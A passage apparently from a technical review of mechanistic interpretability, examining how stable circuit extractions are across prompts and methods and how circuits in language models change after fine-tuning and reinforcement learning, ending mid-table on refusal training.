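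Circuits found from different bootstrap samples of the prompts had an average overlap of 0.561, although the model, task and method were the same. Overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (about 0.79) and with reworded ones (about 0.80). Oddly, new prompts gave more consistent circuits than resampled ones, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original's distinct prompts.

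Much of the variation arises because a single edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. With EAP, which approximates patching using gradients, it often exceeded the average. The search then applies a cut-off, so an edge that scores just above it with one set of prompts can score just below it with another and be left out of the circuit.

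The method's settings also affect which circuit it finds. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one variant of the search produced an indirect object circuit that overlapped by only 0.071 with the typical circuit from the other variants. The circuits were small, with nine and six edges, so they shared one of 14 distinct edges. Both also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, which makes them poor explanations to begin with. The bootstrap average is therefore better evidence of a general problem.

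Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. The average in their own experiments is well below 0.8.

### Overlap that comes from tied scores

An arbitrary software rule can also make two circuits look alike. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The average overlap between the two lists was 0.666 on proofs that both models got right.

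Many heads had tied scores, however, and the software broke ties by the heads' numbers. Suppose two heads stand out in each model and all the others tie. The software fills the other eight places in each top-ten list with the lowest-numbered heads. Even if the heads that stand out differ between the models, the lists share 8 of 12 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.67. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, overlap in their models fell from 0.666 to 0.028. On proofs that the models narrowly got wrong, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

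They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type. Overlap between the two models was 0.163, while random selection that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155. Two extractions from one model, which set the ceiling, overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selection of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Each comparison therefore needs its own chance baseline, including the one that sets the ceiling.

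These results undermine the claim that the two models share a circuit, but they do not show that the models work differently. The models come from separate training runs, so a head in one need not correspond to the head with the same number in the other. Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies report which type of circuit they extracted, how they scored and selected its parts, how they broke ties and what random baseline they used.

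### Different edges that do the same work

Even a reliable difference in edges may not reflect a difference in mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by examining whether Pythia models use separate circuits for rare and common words. In its pure copying task, each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should then output the target. All the words in a prompt came from the same one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to how common each word was.

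In each of five models, the researchers used ACDC to extract circuits for these five conditions from three separate sets of prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. The table shows their average overlap. The values in the chance column come from applying the formula above to the share of edges that the circuits kept.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Same band, different prompts | Different bands |
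|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.366, but circuits for the same band overlap by only 0.385. The low overlap is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words very differently. The gap between the last two columns is small in every model, though statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had consistently more edges. Judged by structure alone, the circuits seemed to specialise slightly.

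The researchers then used a transfer test, which means running a circuit unchanged in a condition other than the one it came from. They started with a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

An efficiency of 1 means the added edges help equally in every condition, and 0 means they help only in the condition where the search found them. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. The other models scored between 0.81 and 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Most edges that looked specific to one kind of word were therefore useful for all kinds.

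The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and did worst in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This is likely because the models have interchangeable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them. Keeping only the edges that every search finds can then break all the routes.

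Some results fit this account less well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that experiment, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 across the matched frequency bands.

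The added edges also kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation made the circuits in the three largest models fail almost completely, so there was little room for an advantage to appear.

### Could the test have found a real difference?

To check that their test could detect two different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue told the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for any circuits, that the two rules used different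 components in those six models.

The same search and transfer test detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from size alone. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between prompt sets for the same rule. Between rules, accuracy fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers, and transfer efficiency was about −0.06. This is convincing evidence that the test can detect a large difference. But the contrast between attention heads and MLPs is about as stark as possible, and two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many more parts.

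The choice of scoring can also hide differences between circuits. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the search selected one of those connections, the looser test keeps all 200. For the core of edges found in all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%. Under the looser test, two quite different sets of edges can both appear to reproduce the model because they involve the same components.

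The search method made a larger difference than word frequency. Circuits from EAP-IG and ACDC overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits answered 2 to 15% of prompts correctly, compared with 88 to 96% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG does well on general benchmarks, but using it to compare models still requires checking that its circuits work on the task being studied.

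### Why several circuits can be correct

Two extractions can differ because the estimates are noisy or because the model contains more than one valid circuit. More prompts would reduce the noise but would not determine which valid circuit to choose. Statisticians call this second problem non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine a single answer.

Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate in tiny networks and found that several circuits and algorithms fitted perfectly. Sampling noise could not explain this, because the search was exhaustive. They also found that some circuits had more than one valid reading as a sequence of logical operations, and that a single algorithm could match several different groups of neurons equally well.

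In large models the two causes are harder to separate. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. The Pythia results also leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways or one redundant mechanism from which a search can select many adequate subsets. Telling these apart would require removing several of the circuits together.

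An engineer who wants to predict or alter a model's behaviour may need only a circuit that allows this, even if it isn't unique. But someone who claims that fine-tuning replaced a mechanism needs to rule out that the old and new circuits were both available all along.

### Certifying the stable edges

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce the noise by holding a vote. Their method can be added to any circuit search:

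1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this, typically 1,000 times, and count how often each edge or component is selected.
3. Include those selected in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude those left out in more than a share τ, and abstain on the rest. The final circuit contains only the included ones.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude an edge would stay the same after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

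r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, the largest number Anani and colleagues report, but each search then uses only about 1% of the examples.

In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for indirect object sentences matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 13% of the model's edges instead of 30%. For the Greater-Than task, they needed 1% instead of 4%. The researchers also report large gains in image classifiers, but these are harder to interpret because they tested each category's circuit only on images of that category. A circuit that gave that category's label to every image would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits averaged 94% while the full model scored 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the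 model's behaviour.

Voting could also miss interchangeable routes in a model. If the search keeps each of two routes about half the time, neither reaches the 95% threshold, and the certified circuit may contain neither. This is a realistic concern, because the Pythia edges that were found in every condition performed weakly. The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the search method, replacement value, or weights. Certification can make the circuits from before and after fine-tuning less noisy, but it cannot establish that they are the same mechanism.

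### Comparing circuits across two models

Tests for comparing circuits have different requirements when the circuits come from different models.

| Test | What the researcher compares | What the models must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Structural overlap | Lists of components or edges | Components that correspond one to one |
| Transfer test | Performance of the old circuit in each model | Components that correspond one to one |
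| Cross-model patching | Output before and after an activation is copied across | Corresponding components whose vectors use the same coordinates |
| Comparison of procedures | The steps each model carries out | The same task |

A transfer test between models keeps the old circuit's edges in the new model and ablates everything else. The resulting score should be compared with that of a fresh circuit found in the new model. Suppose the old circuit answers 90% of prompts correctly in the original model and 80% after fine-tuning, while a fresh circuit of the same size scores 82% in the fine-tuned model and random circuits score 5%. The old edges then work almost as well as those found by a new search, so the 10-point drop is weak evidence of a new mechanism. If the old edges scored only 40%, the new model would probably depend on connections that the old circuit lacks.

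A successful transfer test is also limited evidence that two circuits are the same mechanism. A circuit with a third of the model's edges may transfer because it includes nearly everything useful. The same edges may also carry different information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the name mover heads kept their general role but received different internal signals depending on the sentence template. A transfer test would not detect such a change if the answers stayed correct.

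Cross-model patching tests the information that a component passes on. The researcher runs two models on the same prompt, copies an activation from one into the corresponding place in the other, and lets the second model finish the computation. For example, if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and copying one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original raises the original's accuracy to 75%, then that output carries most of the improvement. Prakash and colleagues used this method in 2024 to study how fine-tuning affects entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where.

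The improvement may have originated in an earlier component that changed the patched head's input. A patch late in the network is especially easy to misread. In a similar experiment within single models, the Pythia study swapped the entire vector at the last word between prompts from different frequency bands. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the output followed the new vector at least 94% of the time. But the most effective layer was always in the last quarter of the network, and in two models it was the final layer. By then the vector may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed regardless of how the model computed it.

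Cross-model patching can also fail when two models do share a mechanism, because models trained from different random starts may represent the same information along different directions. The second model then cannot use a vector from the first. Patching is therefore best suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned descendants. Researchers can also train a map between the two models' coordinates, but then they need to check that the map isn't doing some of the task itself.

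### Comparing edges by importance

Several of these difficulties arise because a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps the scores instead. A "soft circuit" gives every edge e a number, the average change in a performance measure L when that edge is ablated:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

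To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each by score and calculates K, the correlation between the rankings. If four edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one circuit and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the other, K is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if the K between them is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if, for each chosen way of dividing the task into parts, the average K between the soft circuits for two randomly drawn parts is above ε. Parts that come up more often in the task count for more in this average.

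Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 parts by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. With α set at 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although their order should not affect the sum. Accuracy also differed, by more than 20 points for some pairs. Differences between soft circuits can therefore correspond to differences in behaviour.

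However, the number of groups depends on the threshold α. At α = 0.4 all 64 parts belonged to one group, and as α approached 1 each part formed its own group. A natural way to choose α would be to measure K between repeated extractions for the same part. The ranking also gives the order of thousands of unimportant edges the same weight as the order of the few that matter.

One can compare soft circuits before and after fine-tuning because their edges correspond, but they still describe edges rather than algorithms. Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and defends the definition by arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is simpler and should generalise better. That is a reasonable way to judge a model's quality, but it doesn't help decide whether an algorithm has survived a change in the components that carry it out.

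### Comparing the procedures themselves

The most direct way to compare procedures is to propose one and test it on both models with the same interchange interventions. If both models store a carried digit, for example, replacing it should change both models' sums as predicted. This works even if different parts store the digit, but if both models fail the test, they may still share a procedure that nobody has proposed.

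Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the need for a proposal. They define two interpretations, meaning descriptions of a procedure at a chosen level of detail, as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since real networks only approximate such descriptions, they measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are:

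d(A₁, A₂) = the greatest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other set

This is called the Hausdorff distance. If A₁'s implementations were points at 0 and 1 on a line and A₂'s were at 0 and 3, the distance would be 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from its nearest counterpart, the point at 1. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if the distance is below a chosen ε.

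Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the procedure intact.
2. Record the activations of both models and their variants on the same prompts. Measure how well a linear formula can predict one network's activations from another's, in both directions.
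3. Count how often a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. If q is that share, the score is 1 − |2q − 1|.

If the models use the same procedure, the other model should be as close as a variant about half the time, so q is 0.5 and the score is 1. If a variant is always closer, q is 1 and the score is 0.

The researchers first tested the algorithm on networks with known procedures. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. For each program, they produced 100 networks of varying design. Pairs of networks that implemented the same program had high scores. Pairs that implemented different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting program with a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score can reflect partial similarity.

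On indirect object sentences, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the families also differ in training data and design, and either difference could make their activations less alike even if they used the same procedure. A stronger test would compare models from one family that are known to solve the task differently.

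Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far similar activations can justify a conclusion about procedures. Under their assumptions:

(D − E) / (λ + 1) ≤ d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + D + E

D is the difference between the two models' activations. E combines the difference between their outputs with the error in translating linearly between activations and outputs. λ measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations, and ω is the error from using activations in place of the circuit. Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

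The κ terms matter most for claims that a mechanism has survived. The description "the model outputs the right name" fits so many possible networks that κ is enormous, and similar activations are then almost no evidence of whether two such descriptions are equivalent. A more detailed description fits fewer implementations, which makes κ smaller and the upper limit more informative.

Congruity also depends on the circuit search. If the search misses part of the mechanism, a researcher who alters components outside the identified circuit may accidentally change the procedure. For pretrained models, the variants are edited copies of one network and may resemble it more closely than an independently trained network with the same procedure would. A low score between two separately trained models could therefore reflect ordinary differences between training runs, so comparing them needs a baseline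 from pairs already known to share a procedure.

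## Do the responsible components stay the same after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning keeps the same heads and MLPs, so researchers can run an old circuit directly in the fine-tuned model. The results depend largely on whether the model could already do the task before fine-tuning. If it could, most of the heads that mattered before still matter afterwards, often along with others. If it mostly failed, the connections between heads and MLPs change more, and it is less clear what the earlier circuit was doing.

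### A task the model could already do

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied how Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, keeps track of which object is in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven.

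The researchers compared it with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat was trained on synthetic arithmetic problems using low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), and FLoat was trained on the same problems with all its weights updated. Goat and FLoat both improved to 82%, even though arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes.

Prakash and colleagues traced Llama's circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output. They left every MLP running, so the circuit contains only attention heads. It has 72 of them, in four groups:

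1. Five structure readers act where the list mentions the box and collect information about that statement. Their exact role is unknown.
2. Twenty position detectors act at the box's label in the question and find where in the list the right object appears.
3. Seven position transmitters carry that position to the last word.
4. Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

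Evidence for a position signal comes from patching. Suppose a second prompt, with different boxes and objects, asks about the third object in its list. If a group of heads carries a position, patching in their outputs from that prompt should make the model name the third object in the original list. A search for heads with this effect selected 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters. Patching the value fetchers instead carried over the object itself from the second prompt.

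The researchers then ran the 72 heads, unchanged, in all four models and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Accuracy of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
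| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The old circuit recovers 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. These percentages overstate the match, because Llama already scored 0.66. Fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy by 16 points, but the old circuit alone scores only 7 points above Llama, so more than half of Goat's improvement depends on heads outside it.

### A circuit more than twice the size

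Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as approximately a superset of Llama's 72-head circuit. The table compares Llama's circuit with Goat's.

| Group | Heads in Llama | Heads in Goat | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
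| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

Three quarters of the heads in Llama's circuit have the same roles in Goat's circuit, and the same is true for FLoat's. This is far more than chance would give. Llama's circuit has 40 value fetchers and Goat's has 68, and 27 heads are in both groups. Random sets of those sizes, drawn from Llama-7B's 1,024 heads, would share fewer than three on average. But the overlap between the whole circuits is only 54 / 193, or 0.28, and it could be no higher than 0.41 because the circuits differ in size. Thirteen of Llama's value fetchers are not value fetchers in Goat. Five of those are position transmitters in Goat instead, so either their role changed or the search classified them differently.

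Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components, but part of the circuit's growth comes from their procedure. Path patching ranks heads without giving a natural cut-off, so the researchers had to choose how many to consider. They started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model, then pruned the heads that contributed little. The circuits therefore differed in size before pruning, and starting with 200 heads in Llama might also yield a larger circuit there.

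Goat's 175-head circuit scored 0.77 when run in the original Llama, while the smaller 72-head circuit and the full model both scored 0.66. The researchers suspect that Llama also contains heads that work against the right answer, which the test disables. That could explain why the larger circuit beats the full model, but not why it beats the 72-head circuit, since running that circuit also disables most of the network. Many of Goat's extra heads must therefore have already helped with the task in Llama. Removing the seven position transmitters also reduced the 72-head circuit's accuracy to 0.02 but the full Llama's only to 0.23, which suggests that components outside the circuit can partly replace them.

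"The same circuit" is therefore a fair description if it means that the original heads still perform much of the task in the same way, but not if it means all the responsible heads, which the researchers may not have identified even in Llama.

### Which step improved

To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to copy the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of Goat or FLoat. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially.

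Copying the value fetchers' outputs has a larger effect but is less informative, because those outputs contain the object itself and largely give Llama the answer. The transmitters act earlier and carry a position, so their effect is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the position signal. Both results also show that the models still represent this information in compatible ways, since Llama could use vectors from another model.

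In all four models, patching each group had the same kind of effect, which supports the claim that the procedure survived fine-tuning. The description of that procedure is fairly coarse, though, and the researchers could not establish exactly how the model represents position. Extra words at the start of the list barely affected the signal, but an extra statement about a box did affect it, so the model may be counting the statements.

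### Strengthening and corrupting the indirect object circuit

Goat and FLoat were never trained on box problems. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, however, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small directly on 6,360 indirect object sentences and traced the circuit again at several points during training. An epoch is one pass through the training sentences, and the scores are average logit differences. The last column shows the score minus the contribution the researchers report for newly added heads.

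| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.8 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.2 |

The original heads gave 87% of the full model's score before fine-tuning, about 80% after one or three epochs, and 98% after 100, so the old circuit explains the model better at the end than at the start. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the higher scores to existing heads performing their functions more strongly, other heads taking on the same functions, and some backup name movers becoming regular ones. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they lower the score.

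These gains are mostly in confidence. GPT-2 small already ranked the right name higher in more than 99% of sentences, so the training could add little new ability. Less specialised training also left a faithful circuit of about the same size. Circuits in versions of GPT-2 trained on instructions, mathematical papers and Wikipedia text recovered 97 to 100% of the models' scores.

Fine-tuning the model on wrong answers was more revealing. In one dataset, "Mark gave flowers to" ended with "Mark" instead of "Rebecca". After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now wrote the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it instead of the other name. The S-inhibition heads, which had steered attention away from the repeated name, now had almost no effect.

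When Chhabra and colleagues copied each head's attention pattern from the corrupted model into the original, the heads with the largest effects were mostly those of the original circuit. A list of the important heads would therefore have looked much the same before and after corruption, even though the procedure had changed and the model now gave the opposite answer.

After fine-tuning on a second dataset, in which the sentences ended with a random name, the name movers stopped copying the right name and the S-inhibition heads suppressed both names. Retraining either corrupted model on correct sentences brought back a circuit like the original, with some added heads. The Greater-Than task showed a similar pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery. The researchers interpret the recovery as the model returning to its old mechanism. To show that the old mechanism made relearning easier,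 they would also need to compare it with a model that had never had that mechanism.

### Old skills beneath new behaviour

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) included that kind of control in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They studied transformers compiled from known programs and small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned to count the "a"s in a string and was then fine-tuned to count the "b"s. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one.

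Models with little earlier practice at counting "b" took this shortcut and failed on strings where the two counts were unrelated. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and made the models worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper around the old capability. A linear readout could still recover the count of "a" from the model's activations, although this alone would not show that the model used it.

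Wrappers did not appear under every condition. The strongest evidence for them comes from fine-tuning at one hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At one tenth of that rate, with no shortcut in the data, the compiled model changed which letters it attended to.

The researchers also trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again. Models with plenty of earlier practice at both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice at "b" took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The old skill evidently made relearning faster, but only modestly for the models with little practice at "b".

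A test with small story-writing models gave a similar result. The researchers taught models to write stories with plot twists and then trained them to leave twists out. One form of this training reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% in the first model and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%.

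An attribution can therefore remain correct after the behaviour it explained has disappeared, because some components may still compute the old result while a few others stop it from reaching the output. Fine-tuning can also specialise an existing pathway for a new use. For example, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classifies PowerShell commands using a pathway through late attention layers that it inherited from Llama.

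### Arithmetic the model mostly got wrong

Results from fine-tuning that improves a skill the model already has may be weak evidence about fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Wang and colleagues (not the team that traced the indirect object circuit) raised this objection in 2025, so they chose arithmetic tasks on which models did badly before fine-tuning. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, started at 46.9% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, and at 9.9% with numbers up to 500. It also had to multiply and divide, continue number sequences, find least common multiples and evaluate linear functions.

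The researchers used EAP-IG to extract a circuit with 5% of the model's edges at the start and at ten later points in training. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both changed less as training went on. The circuits gained nodes mainly in the middle and late layers, while edges were added and removed mostly in the middle layers. The early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes when the researchers trained all the weights, used two alternatives to LoRA, or repeated the addition experiment on models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

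Some of the difference between edges and nodes comes from how the researchers counted changes. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If fine-tuning replaces 19 of a head's 20 edges in the circuit, many edges count as changed but the node does not. The rate also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that falls just below the cut-off and then returns counts twice.

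Wang and colleagues measured how much the edges varied when they altered between 10 and 90% of the prompts, but they did not subtract this variation from the change during training. The two-to-three-fold ratio therefore shows that edges change faster than nodes, but not how much of the change in edges comes from new mechanisms.

### A faithful circuit for a failed task

Circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour both before and after fine-tuning, with faithfulness above 80% on most tasks. Even the addition circuit from the model that had not been trained on arithmetic reached 77.5%. This is surprising at first, because a model that usually gives the wrong sum seems to have no addition circuit.

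However, faithfulness measures how well the circuit matches the model, not whether the answer is right. If a model completes "37 + 48 =" with 75 and the circuit does too, the circuit is faithful but explains an error. It might recognise a sum, read the two numbers and produce a two-digit number about the right size. After fine-tuning, the model would still need most of those steps, along with whatever makes the answer exact. We would then expect the circuits before and after fine-tuning to share many nodes but differ in many edges.

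The choice of altered prompts makes this more likely. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues changed the operation, for example from plus to minus. A model that has learned only that subtraction gives smaller numbers would respond to that change, and the search would return the edges responsible. They also found that altering the prompts changed the pretrained model's circuits less than those of a model with random weights. This is good evidence that the circuits reflect something the model had learned, but that could be the format of a sum rather than how to add.

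The model may have been guessing before fine-tuning and calculating afterwards, in which case the two circuits produce different behaviours. A transfer test on sums would show whether the old edges contribute to the new ability, but Wang and colleagues compared lists of edges instead.

### Training hardest where the circuit changed

Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to guide fine-tuning. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares circuits from before and after an initial round of fine-tuning and picks the five layers whose edges changed most. It then fine-tunes the original model with LoRA corrections of rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. A higher rank gives a correction more adjustable parameters. The table compares this method with rank 16 everywhere, which uses slightly more parameters, and with rank 32 in five random layers.

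| Task | Before (%) | Rank 16 everywhere (%) | Random layers (%) | Most changed layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract, up to 100 | 46.9 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Up to 200 | 24.9 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Up to 400 | 12.2 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Up to 500 | 9.9 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| Multiply and divide | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
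| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The average gain over ordinary LoRA is 2.46 percentage points, and much of it comes from sequences. CircuitLoRA beat the random choice of layers on every task, which suggests that the circuit comparison found layers where extra capacity is useful. But the chosen layers often had a higher learning rate too, so the gain over ordinary LoRA may not come from the ranks alone. The method uses the circuits only to choose layers, so its success is weak evidence that the individual edges are right.

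### Reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning, often after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In online methods such as PPO and GRPO, the model generates answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses prepared pairs of better and worse answers.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning fine-tuning. The researchers used a variant of edge attribution patching to score the edges between whole attention layers and MLPs, on mathematics problems that each model answered correctly both before and after training. After online training, the average size of the scores usually rose. On GSM8K, a set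 of school mathematics problems, it rose by 13% in a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO and by 20% in a Mistral model trained with PPO. The scores also became less concentrated in a few edges. In a Qwen model trained with DPO, the average fell by 1%, although the scores again became less concentrated. Results were less consistent when the researchers analysed only the first few per cent of each answer's usual length.

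Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training activates pathways that supervised fine-tuning had left underused, because the model explores a wider range of solutions. Their measurements do not test this directly. An average score can rise without any change in which edges matter most, and the scores also depend on how confident a model is in its own output. Only one of the four pairs used DPO, and it also differed from the others in its base model and data. The researchers kept only problems that both versions solved, which excluded those the model learned to solve through reinforcement learning.

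*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracks individual attention heads and reports rather different results. During GRPO training of Qwen models, some heads joined the set responsible for reasoning and later dropped out. The final set was small and had limited overlap with the middle and late heads that emerged under supervised fine-tuning. Changing the strength of these heads in the original model reproduced the gains and losses on different tasks, which is some evidence that the heads cause those changes. The heads involved were more widely spread in Llama-3.2.

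These findings could both be true, even though one describes more active pathways and the other a small set of heads. Zhang and colleagues treated an entire attention layer as one node, so a new head inside it would not appear as a new component. A small number of new heads could emerge while average scores between whole layers rose. Before the turnover of heads during training counts as exploration, it also needs to be compared with the variation between repeated searches of an unchanged model.

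### Three ways to train a refusal

Different training methods can also make different components responsible for similar behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning used example responses, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written reasoning before the decision, and ORPO used pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then patched activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 256 pairs. A component with a positive effect promotes refusal, and one with a negative effect suppresses it.

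| Model | Example responses | Added reasoning | Preferred and rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | The layer 31 MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over MLPs |
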